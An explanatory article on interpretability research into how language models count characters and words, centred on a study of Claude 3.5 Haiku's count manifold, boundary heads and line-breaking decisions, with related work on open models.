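In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) gave models a sequence of 512 symbols with four regions in square brackets and asked for the number of ones in each region. Each model had one layer to read the sequence and one to answer, each with a single attention head. Models did far better when the reading layer used a causal mask. The most accurate models had no position encoding and came close to 100% accuracy, but many training runs without position encoding failed. Training runs with rotary encoding reached good solutions more often, while those with learned positions did poorly.

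In the first layer of the best model, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it, which marks the region that the 1 belongs to. In the second layer, the head attends to the 1s in the requested region and to a start marker. The 1s raise the scores of high numbers, the marker raises the scores of low numbers, and the balance between them produces a peak at the right count. The peak widens as the count rises, so the model's predictions are less certain for large counts.

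The best rotary models used the same method, relying on the parts of the vector that the encoding rotates too slowly for position to matter much. Rotary encoding therefore does not rule out attention based on the tokens alone, although Chang and Bisk's models failed to learn it.

Other models were just as accurate on the training distribution but used something else in place of the start marker. Some used the closing brackets, which always numbered four in training. These models still worked on sequences of 300 symbols but failed when there were only three regions. Suppose the head attends equally to the ones and the closing brackets. Twelve ones then get 12/16 of the attention in training but 12/15 when a bracket is missing, which is the share that 16 ones got in training. Other models used the zeros, which make up roughly half of each sequence. These models failed on shorter sequences but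 still worked with three regions.

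## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

Unlike these small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to count characters from ordinary text, some of which has lines of limited width. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how the model does this. They had access to its weights, so they could trace the count from the embedding table onwards.

### The line-breaking task

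Source code, chat logs, court rulings and old emails often have lines of limited width. A model cannot predict the line breaks just by counting tokens, because tokens range in length from one character to more than ten.

The text never states the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and put in new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed limit. They used limits of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. The character count at each token included the token's own characters.

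With a limit of 40 characters, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34. The next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so a reader who saw only this line break could infer a limit between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, and the next word, "a", would have brought it to 42, which leaves only 40 and 41 as possible limits.

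Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to infer a text's line-length limit within a few lines. In a test on 200 texts with limits from 20 to 140 characters, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line, whatever the limit.

### Ten features and one curve

The team first tried to find the count with only probes and patching, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They did better with a dictionary of features. To build one, researchers train a second network to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set, here 10 million. Each direction is a feature, and its strength at a given token is its activation. The method needs no labels, so it can reveal quantities that nobody thought to look for.

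Two of the features active on "called", the last word of the aluminum example, seemed to depend on the position in the line. One responded to character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to about 45 to 65. These ranges are only rough, since the second feature was active at a true count of 42. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activation of every feature at each character count and found ten whose activation rose and fell smoothly with the count.

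The ranges of these ten features overlap, so two features are active for most character counts. The ranges also widen as the count rises, from a few characters at the start of a line to many more at the end of a long one. Neuroscientists have found similar patterns in animal brains, which contain "place cells" that fire at particular locations. Animal brains also respond less precisely to larger numbers.

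The number ten does not seem to be an artifact of the method, because dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. But the features also depend on things other than the character count. Three features in one dictionary all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another is more active in long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

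As one feature fades and the next grows, the internal vector moves gradually from one direction to another, which suggests a continuous curve. To look for this curve, the team averaged the residual stream at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 mean vectors.

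Within these six dimensions, the mean vectors lie in order along a curve called the count manifold. It looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes near a feature's direction. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models.

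A linear probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line. After the second layer, a probe that predicts the count from the residual stream reaches an R² of 0.985, which means that its predictions account for 98.5% of the variation in the true count. But a linear probe measures only how far a vector extends in one direction, so it can predict the count accurately even if the representation curves in other directions, just as height alone shows how many steps a person has climbed on a spiral staircase.

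An R² this high can also occur with sizeable errors. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43, and an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a probe that scores each of the 150 possible counts separately, and its typical error at the same stage was 5 characters too.

So the count is approximate at this point in the network, although some of the error may come from the probe. An error of 5 characters doesn't matter when the next word clearly fits or clearly doesn't, but in the aluminum example the word exceeds the limit by only one character. The model's estimate becomes sharper in later layers. In probes trained after each of the first four layers, the similarity between different counts falls off more steeply with each layer, so nearby counts become easier to tell apart.

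### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for different counts can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and explain it as the result of fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

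Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. A small error in the count would then have a small effect, and the model could not confuse two distant counts. But this arrangement needs about as many dimensions as there are counts. The model has to store a lot of other information in the same residual stream, and it uses only about six dimensions for the count.

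A toy model shows what happens when the ideal pattern has to fit into fewer dimensions. In this model, 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle, so that there are no ends, and their vectors have the ideal similarities in 150 dimensions. PCA then keeps only the five most important dimensions.

Because the similarity of two counts depends only on the distance between them, these five dimensions turn out to be simple waves. One is constant, two are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle around the circle, and two are a sine and a cosine that complete two cycles. If all five have equal weight, the similarity between two counts separated by an angle θ is

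(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The table compares this with a circle in two dimensions, where the similarity is cos θ. The 150 counts go once around the circle, so two counts that are 15 apart are separated by 36 degrees.

| Distance between counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in two dimensions | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

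The extra dimensions make it easier to distinguish counts that are fairly close together. At a distance of 15, they lower the similarity from 0.81 to 0.65. They also cause a small bump at a distance of 75, where the ideal similarity is 0, but this does little harm because the bump is far below the peak of 1. The faster waves also give the curve its rippled shape, since a path that goes round once in one plane while going round twice in another looks rippled from most angles.

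Unlike the toy version, the model's curve has two ends and becomes less precise at high counts. Waves of this kind still describe it well. They explain at most 10% less of the variance than PCA, which gives the maximum possible for the same number of dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without PCA. They simulated 100 points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more.

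These models show that a rippled curve is a good solution to the packing problem, but they don't show that training produced one for that reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive ripples from the statistics of text. For example, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that in simple word-embedding models, such statistics produce vectors made of waves, with slow waves forming the overall loop or arc and faster waves forming the ripples. The predicted shapes closely match the vectors for months and years in real language models.

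The mathematics is much the same in both explanations, because any similarity that depends only on distance breaks down into waves, but the explanations differ on where the similarity comes from. Karkada and colleagues' proof concerns words that occur together in text, so it does not directly apply to character counts, which the model has to compute. The packing explanation therefore seems to fit line-breaking better, although the statistics of wrapped text could also contribute.

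### Why one dimension is not enough

Layer normalization is one obstacle to storing the character count as a distance along a single direction in the residual stream that grows with every character. It rescales each vector before a layer uses it, so the layer's output depends mostly on the vector's direction and not its length.

Suppose the model stores a count c as a distance of c/10 in one direction, and the rest of the residual stream is a fixed vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Going from a count of 1 to 2 turns the combined vector by 5.6 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by less than 0.03 degrees, which small amounts of noise would easily hide. Smaller steps would spread the angles more evenly but make low counts harder to distinguish. If the counts were instead placed around a circle, each of the 150 steps could be 2.4 degrees. A curve that also bends through more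 dimensions can separate the counts more widely without making any vector longer.

The other problem is comparing the count with the line width. Attention heads compare two vectors with a dot product. If the count and the width were both single numbers, the dot product would just multiply them. For a width of 50, a count of 45 would score 2,250 and a count of 90 would score 4,500, so the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the limit. With a curve, a head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a chosen width. The model uses this alignment to detect that the end of a line is near.

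Giving each count its own dimension would avoid both problems but would take 150 dimensions. It would also be sensitive to noise, because the vector for 42 would be as different from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 150.

### From token lengths to a character count

The embedding table already encodes the length of each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with a ripple in a third dimension. They also found features for short, medium and long tokens, but some common tokens activate none of them. The team suspects that features specific to each of these tokens also represent its length.

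Attention heads then have to combine the lengths. A simplified version with one head shows how this could work even though attention computes averages. At the start of a line, the head places all its attention on the preceding line break, which serves as an attention sink. Each new token then takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the line break. The line break contributes nothing to the output, and each token contributes a vector whose length is proportional to its number of characters. The output is therefore

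α × (total number of characters in the line)

With α = 0.05 and tokens of 7, 5 and 7 characters, the output is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The output is proportional to the total character count because each token's share of attention stays the same as the line grows, whereas in the 1/(1+k) construction every new token reduces the share of the others. The drawback of a fixed share is that after 1/α tokens, 20 in this case, no attention remains on the line break to shift to new tokens.

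The heads in the model's first layer do something similar, but each covers a different part of the line and gives only a rough estimate. A head attends only to the line break for the first s tokens after it, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. The share of attention that remains on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains.

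The head converts this into characters at about four per token. (The median token has 4 characters and the average about 4.5.) When all its attention is on the line break, it favours a count of about 4s. When none of it is, it favours about 4(s + r). In between, its output is a blend of the two. It then adjusts the result according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

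One of these heads, L0H1, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds weight to counts of 5 to 20 and removes weight from counts of 30 to 80. Low counts are likely at this point because three tokens average about 15 characters and rarely exceed 30. Once the head stops attending to the line break entirely, it defaults to a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it shifts weight towards counts of 10 to 35 and away from those above 40. Tokens of five or more characters have the opposite effect.

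### An example with three heads

The text of the aluminum example can show how several such heads work together. Suppose the tokenizer splits "element with atomic number 13, also called" into eight tokens with 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, for a total of 42, counting each space as part of the word that follows it. The table gives three invented heads' estimates of this total at the last token. Each head starts from four characters per token and then corrects for the exact lengths of the tokens it attends to. Real heads are less precise.

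| Head | Tokens before it leaves the line break (s) | Maximum spread (r) | Estimate from number of tokens | Correction for length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 32 | +6 | 38 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 48 | None | 48 |

Head A no longer attends to the line break, so it starts from (4 + 4) × 4 = 32. The last four tokens have 3 + 1 + 5 + 7 = 16 characters, which is average, so the head makes no correction. Its result is 10 too low because the long tokens came earlier in the line.

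Head B gives a tenth of its attention to each of the last six tokens and four tenths to the line break. Its starting estimate is therefore six tenths of the way from 8 to 48, which is also 32. The six tokens have 30 characters, 6 more than average, which raises the estimate to 38. This is still 4 too low because the head gives no attention to the first two tokens, which are also longer than average.

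Head C still attends only to the line break, so it can indicate only that the line has no more than about 12 tokens, or 48 characters. It becomes useful later in the line, when A and B have reached their limits and respond only to the lengths of recent tokens.

Each head adds a vector to the residual stream as evidence for some counts and against others. The sum of these vectors, rather than an average of the three numbers, determines the model's overall estimate. In the example, A and B would provide evidence for counts in the thirties, while C would provide evidence against counts far above 48.

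The same three heads show how a curve can arise from parts that are almost straight. In the real model, each first-layer head's output varies nearly along a single line. If A, B and C each have their own direction, and we ignore the corrections for length, only B's output changes as the text grows from two tokens to four, so the sum moves in B's direction. From four to eight tokens, A and B both change and the sum moves diagonally. Only B changes from eight to twelve tokens, and only C from twelve to twenty-four. The path bends whenever a head starts or stops responding, and with more heads and gradual transitions it becomes a smooth curve.

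Gurnee and colleagues measured how accurately the real heads count together by adding up their outputs and taking the count whose probe best matched the sum as the estimate. The estimates had an R² of 0.93 for five important heads in the first layer and 0.97 for eleven heads in the first two layers. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, typical errors would be roughly 11.5 and 7.5 characters.

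The second-layer heads improve the estimate because they can use the first layer's results as well as the token lengths. Their inputs already lie on a curve, so each head's output is curved too. The analysis leaves out the MLP blocks, which affected the count representation a quarter as much as attention did.

The model therefore estimates the count from the number of tokens and improves the estimate with several corrections, rather than adding up exact token lengths. The estimate is probably least accurate on lines with unusually long or short tokens, especially where few heads attend to them.

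### Does the model use the curve?

To test whether the model relies on the count manifold, Gurnee and colleagues removed the manifold's most important directions from the residual stream at one early layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

Removing the count directions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. This suggests that the directions carry little unrelated information, since removing them should otherwise have hurt predictions of ordinary words too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In lines of 150 characters, removing three count directions raised the model's average error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random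 directions had no effect.

Ablation shows that line-breaking depends on these directions, but it does not show that a particular point on the curve stands for a particular count. A second experiment tested this by changing the count to chosen values. At the end of the aluminum example, where the true count is 42, the researchers replaced the internal vector a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the mean vector for a count of 42 and μ_c is the mean vector for some other count c. This leaves everything specific to the sentence in place and changes only the part that is typical of the count. They did this in three adjacent early layers. They also changed the vector at the previous word, "also", to a count six lower than c, so that the two positions remained consistent.

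If the model reads the count from these vectors, a low value of c should make it predict "aluminum", because the line would seem to have plenty of room. Substituting different counts did change whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the count manifold was enough. This is stronger evidence than the ablation because it shows that the position along the curve influences the decision, but the experiment used a single sentence.

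## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

After "element with atomic number 13, also called", the line is 42 characters long, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has an estimate of that count. To decide whether to break the line, it also needs the line width and the length of the next word. The line width here is 50 characters, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum.", takes 10, counting the space before it and the full stop, so the model should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues paired this prompt with one in which the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". The count is again 42, but a space and "tin" bring it only to 46, so the model should write the word on the same line.

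The steps of this decision appear in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthen or weaken others on a single prompt. In the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the limit. These, together with features for the next word, activate features that predict a line break.

### Where the model keeps the line width

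The model represents the width of a line at the newline token that ends it. Newline tokens have their own features for the number of characters since the previous newline, and the ranges of these features overlap, like those of the character-count features. The researchers hadn't expected to find the width only at newlines, which is one reason their early probing went badly.

The model seems to measure the line width by counting characters in much the same way as it does within a line, but with a partly different set of attention heads. This is probably because using the last line break as an attention sink needs some adjustment when the current token is itself a line break.

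As in the Gettysburg example, the earlier lines only narrow down the limit. The two earlier lines of the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters. Their next words, "the" and "element", would have brought them to 53 and 55, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit, so even a perfect counter could not be certain that a line break comes next. Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

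### How boundary heads compare count and width

Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the current character count with the line width in attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. To score an earlier token, a head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and the earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The score is the dot product of the query and key. In a boundary head, the query carries the current character count, and the key of an earlier newline token carries the line width. On the aluminum prompt, the strongest contributions to one score came from a feature for counts of 35 to 50 and a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters.

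The team trained a probe for each count and each width from 1 to 150 and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25, so the two curves lie mostly in different directions. The boundary head's matrices bring the highest similarities close to 1 and align each count with a width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

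The circle from the previous section, with 2.4 degrees per character, shows how a head can do this. A count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees and a width of 50 is at 120 degrees, so rotating all the counts forward by 19.2 degrees aligns the two. The same rotation aligns a count of 92 with a width of 100, so a single head can detect that 8 characters remain at any line width. With the five-dimensional similarities from the same section, a width of 50 would then have a similarity of 1 with a count of 42, 0.65 with a count of 27 and 0 with a count of 12.

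A fixed matrix can perform this turn because the representation behaves like a set of waves. For a single wave,

cos(θ + δ) = cos θ cos δ − sin θ sin δ

sin(θ + δ) = sin θ cos δ + cos θ sin δ

The angle θ depends on the count, but cos δ and sin δ are constants that the head's weights can hold. Faster waves work the same way but turn by a larger angle. For most strongly curved paths, including those from the simulation of attracting and repelling points, no matrix can slide the path along itself. Such a path would be much harder to compare with the line width, which suggests a reason for the wave-like shape beyond efficient packing.

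The ripples carry over into the comparison, so a count also slightly matches some distant widths. Softmax reduces the effect of these false matches. For example, if a head multiplies the similarities by 10, a perfect match scores 10 and a false match with a similarity of 0.2 scores 2, so softmax gives the perfect match about 3,000 times as much weight.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's attention to the newline peaks when the line is a certain distance from the limit, so the head responds in much the same way at two different distances, one on either side of the peak. Head 0, for example, cannot distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17. Confusing the two would be a serious error in the aluminum prompt, because "aluminum." fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

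The model solves this problem with several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. To study their combined output, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each number of remaining characters below 40. The table shows where the output of each of three heads changes most.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
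| Head 2 | 5–15 |

At any distance from 5 to 20 characters remaining, the outputs of two of the three heads change quickly. At 8 characters, these are heads 0 and 2. Head 1's output changes little between 5 and 10 characters but a lot between 10 and 17, so it helps separate the two distances that head 0's output doesn't distinguish.

As with the counting heads in the first layer, each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions on which the different distances are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions capture 92% of the variance. Representing the character count takes six dimensions, probably because it covers a much larger range.

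After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that there had to be others to supply the curvature. Boundary heads do occur in several layers, usually in groups of about three with similar offsets. The correct prediction is good evidence for the geometric account, which might otherwise have only described one head.

### How the model decides whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate features that respond to the distance from the line-length limit, regardless of the next word. These features are active near the end of the line in both the aluminum and the tin prompt. The model has to combine them with its prediction of the next word before it can decide whether to break the line.

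To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors from about 90% of the way through its layers. They did this for each number of characters remaining in the line and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so changing one quantity hardly affects the directions that represent the other. Each set also forms a fairly straight curve over this short range.

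This makes the decision simple. If r is the number of characters remaining and w is the number the next word needs, the model should break the line when

w − r > 0

On a graph of w against r, the line w = r separates the cases that fit from those that don't. "Aluminum." (r = 8, w = 10) falls on the side where the model should start a new line of text, and "tin" (r = 8, w = 4) falls on the other side. In the model's internal space, the dividing line becomes a plane, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to tell the two cases apart.

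The team found this plane from the averages and then tested it on individual tokens in real text. A randomly chosen place where the line should break scored higher than a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions. Others arise because the averages were sorted by the length of the actual next token, which the model doesn't always predict correctly. These results show that a flat boundary can recover most of the decision from the model's vectors, but they don't prove that the model uses exactly that boundary.

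The attribution graph gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. The most influential feature in the aluminum prompt is a "break predictor", which is active when the next word would exceed the line width. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for being near the limit. Other features, called "break suppressors", lower the probability of a newline when the next word only just fits. With 8 characters remaining, for instance, a seven-character word would activate a suppressor, while a ten-character word would activate a predictor.

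Some break predictors and suppressors also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This is useful because the model may be wrong about the next word, and any word that continues the line must be short enough to fit.

A more thorough method would be to give the newline the combined probability of every word that is too long to fit. Suppose that, without a line limit, a model gives 60% to a ten-character word and 40% to a four-character one. With 8 characters remaining, it should then give 60% to a newline and 40% to the shorter word. Haiku does not seem to work this way. When the team removed the line breaks from a prompt, the probabilities of the possible next words changed considerably, by more than a shift of probability to the newline would explain. The model seems to rely mainly on the length of the most likely word.

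### Changing the number of characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues repeated their two character-count interventions on the two dimensions that represent characters remaining. Removing these dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

The second experiment replaced the true distance at the end of the aluminum prompt with other distances. With ten or more characters remaining, "aluminum." would fit. Changing the distance changed the model's prediction of a newline, even though the text stayed the same. Together with the earlier experiment on the character count, this supports the order of steps in the attribution graph, in which the count affects the distance and the distance affects the break. Each experiment used only one prompt.

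A precise count may not be enough for good line-breaking. Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its internal character counts closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes the training caused. Copying vectors from later layers recovered much more of the improvement, which suggests that steps after the count may be an important source of error. These experiments did not examine boundary heads.

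### Visual illusions

If the model measures lines from one newline to the next, drawing its counting heads' attention away from the newline should disturb its measurements. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such cases by checking what these heads do in other kinds of text. They found that some of these heads, which normally attend from a newline to the previous newline, attended to "@@" instead.

The string "@@" occurs in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff line such as "@@ -14,30 +31,24 @@ export interface", the part up to the second "@@" gives line numbers and the rest comes from the file. It therefore makes sense to start after the second "@@" when measuring the width of the original code.

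The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, while keeping the lines the same length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly, probably because it stored the wrong line width. For example, if the marker came 20 characters into a 49-character line, counting from there would give a width of less than 30, which would not line up with a count of 42 in any boundary head. Because the heads also attended to the newline, the actual error may have been smaller.

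An odd string in the middle of a sentence might disrupt the prediction for other reasons, so the team tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Half repeated one character, as "@@" does. Most strings moderately changed the newline's probability from its original 0.79, but the newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than different ones. The few strings with a large effect were mostly ones used in code or as separators, such as ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and a pair of backticks. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to affect the prediction more.

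The counter therefore seems to have learned from its training text which marks to start counting from. Starting at a separator is usually right in code, tables and diffs, where a separator often begins a new stretch of text, but in ordinary prose it causes an error. A program that counted the characters since the last newline would avoid this error, because its count would not depend on which characters they were.

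The correlation with attention supports this explanation, but a string such as "}}" may also make the text look more like code, where the model might expect different line breaks. Inserting the strings while holding the heads' attention fixed would help separate the two effects.

A further test makes the measuring explanation more convincing. The team asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter and inserted "@@" into one of them. This changed its answer, whichever order the options came in. But if the part after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as shorter. We would expect this if the model measured from the marker, and a general confusion about the type of text explains it less well. The result also suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to break lines and to answer explicit questions about length.

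### What the study leaves unexplained

The largest gap in the explanation is how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. If a paragraph in the aluminum text ended with a line of only 12 characters, the longest line would still be 49 characters, but an average that gave half its weight to the newest line would fall from about 48 to 30. The longest line would be a poor guide, however, if the text later became narrower. The study did not examine how the model adapts to changing widths.

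The model has some information about the limit besides the length of the last line. The team found features at line breaks that represent how far short of the limit a line ended. These help predict the next word, which must have been too long for the remaining space. For instance, the second line of the aluminum prompt ended 3 characters short, which rules out a very short word at the start of the third. To compute this shortfall, the model must already have an estimate of the limit, but the features don't show how it gets one.

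Todd and colleagues' results suggest that estimating the line width is a major difficulty for Llama. With only one to three earlier lines, its average error was 32.9 characters, far above its overall average. Fine-tuning on line-breaking reduced this to 6.8, so even a few lines contain most of the necessary information. The original model may have needed more lines to infer the width, or to recognise that the text had a fixed width at all.

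Words that take several tokens are another problem. If a tokenizer split "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", the first piece would take only five characters with its space and would fit in the remaining 8, but the whole word would not. Punctuation causes the same problem, since with 9 characters remaining, "aluminum" would fit but its full stop would not. The model must therefore sometimes account for text beyond the next token, and the flat boundary doesn't explain how. Gurnee and colleagues think there must be another mechanism for these cases.

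The study also does not explain how the model handles uncertainty. The model's early estimate of the character count is typically off by 5 characters, the limit in the example could be any of four values, and several next words of different lengths may be plausible. A good predictor would take all of this into account. Haiku gave a newline a probability of 0.79, so it was not certain, but we cannot tell from that figure which of these sources of uncertainty was responsible.

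It is also unclear how many other models break lines this way. T-Tech's work on open models covered the count curves but did not test boundary heads or the final decision. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for heads that "twist" the representations of quantities such as indentation, and found much stronger effects in Qwen3-4B than in two Gemma 2 models. But its score measures how much a head changes the distances between values. A pure rotation preserves those distances and would score zero, so the score cannot show whether a head lines up one curve with another, as Haiku's boundary heads do. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found this kind of alignment in Llama 3.1 70B, which is the closest match so far.

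## Length counters in other models and tasks

Llama 3.1 70B can write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word. Dunefsky and colleagues tested it with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For lengths up to 10 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words. Its errors grew slowly after that, and at 24 words the median error was still below 4 words.

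### Counting down to the end of a sentence

The researchers used patching to find where the model stores the target length. Suppose it answers the 10-word prompt with "She saw Saturn through her grandfather's old but powerful telescope" and a 6-word version with "She saw Saturn through her telescope". They would cut off the longer sentence after "her", where the two sentences diverge. Then they would copy a vector from the 6-word prompt into the 10-word prompt and check how strongly the model now favoured "telescope" as the next word.

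The vector at "-word", the token after the number, mattered most. Copying it had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 (of 80) and very little after that. The length therefore seems to reach "-word" by about layer 4, and later tokens last read it from there in layer 18.

Only three attention heads in layer 18 carry much information from the "-word" token to later tokens. Head 28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the very end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is largest just before the target length, in both short and long sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. The evidence for their role is indirect because the paper does not report removing the heads to test whether sentences then end at the wrong length.

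### Lengths the model infers from context

The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts containing random strings of letters and digits between backticks. All the strings in a prompt had the same length, so the model could predict where the next one would end.

To find out where the model stores this length, they took prompts with three strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and overwrote the vectors at the closing backticks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. They then recorded the first point in the third string at which the model predicted a closing backtick. This point was usually close to the shorter length, and the prediction was nearly as accurate as when the prompt contained the shorter strings. The closing backtick therefore stores the length of the string it ends, just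 as the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the width of the line it ends.

Lengths in different units also have similar representations. The team compared the keys that the countdown heads read from "-word" with those they read at the end of random strings and DNA sequences. They matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind that had the most similar key. The matched lengths were nearly proportional, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. If the factor between words and characters were 4, for example, the key for a 10-word sentence would best match the key for a 40-character string. This suggests that the heads measure an amount of text, perhaps in tokens, rather than counting words or characters.

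The comparison works much as it does in Haiku's boundary heads. The keys for different lengths lie on one curve and the queries for different positions on another. In heads 24 and 30, a query matches a key best when the current position equals the stored length. Head 28 matches each position with a somewhat longer length, which fits its earlier activity. All three heads share the same keys, so this offset must come from how each head computes its queries. The similarities also show the "ringing" that Gurnee and colleagues found, in which distant lengths become slightly similar again.

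### Other uses of the countdown

Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other tasks that involve these heads by building probes from the output of layer 18's attention. One probe was the average output two words before the end of a sentence minus the average output elsewhere. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. A language model summarised the passages with the strongest responses, and the researchers chose the most interesting ones by hand.

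| Text in which a probe responded | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of files) | The format, which has 64 digits |
| Cells in plain-text tables | The width of the cells in the row above |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| A series of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the chatbot's reply |
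| A rounded number | The number of digits requested |
| Haiku | The pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |

Such a counter is useful for writing tables, for example. A plain-text table lines up only if every cell in a column has the same width, so the model must add the right number of spaces after each entry. The probe responded towards the end of each cell.

These examples are weaker evidence than the patching experiments. The researchers picked them by hand, so the examples do not show how often the probes respond to text that has nothing to do with length. The probes also use the output of the whole attention layer, so other heads may contribute. In the haiku, the least convincing case, the probe was active on most of the poem, strongest at the line break after the second line and negative at the line break after the first. A countdown to the end of each line would not produce this pattern.

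### The count manifold in open models

Other researchers looked for Haiku's count manifold in smaller open models. Sinii (2026) wrote in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* that the results differed from Anthropic's, but Sinii's draft ends before describing how. A month later, Sinii and Nikita Balagansky described two differences in a study published at T-Tech. The count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and the curve was clean in its first three dimensions but usually less regular in the next three.

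T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and trained linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table gives results for each model's best layer. The typical errors are calculated from R², assuming that counts are spread evenly along the line.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² (layer) | Typical probe error, in characters | Variance in three dimensions |
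|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 0.791 (5) | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 (18) | 31 | 98.2% |
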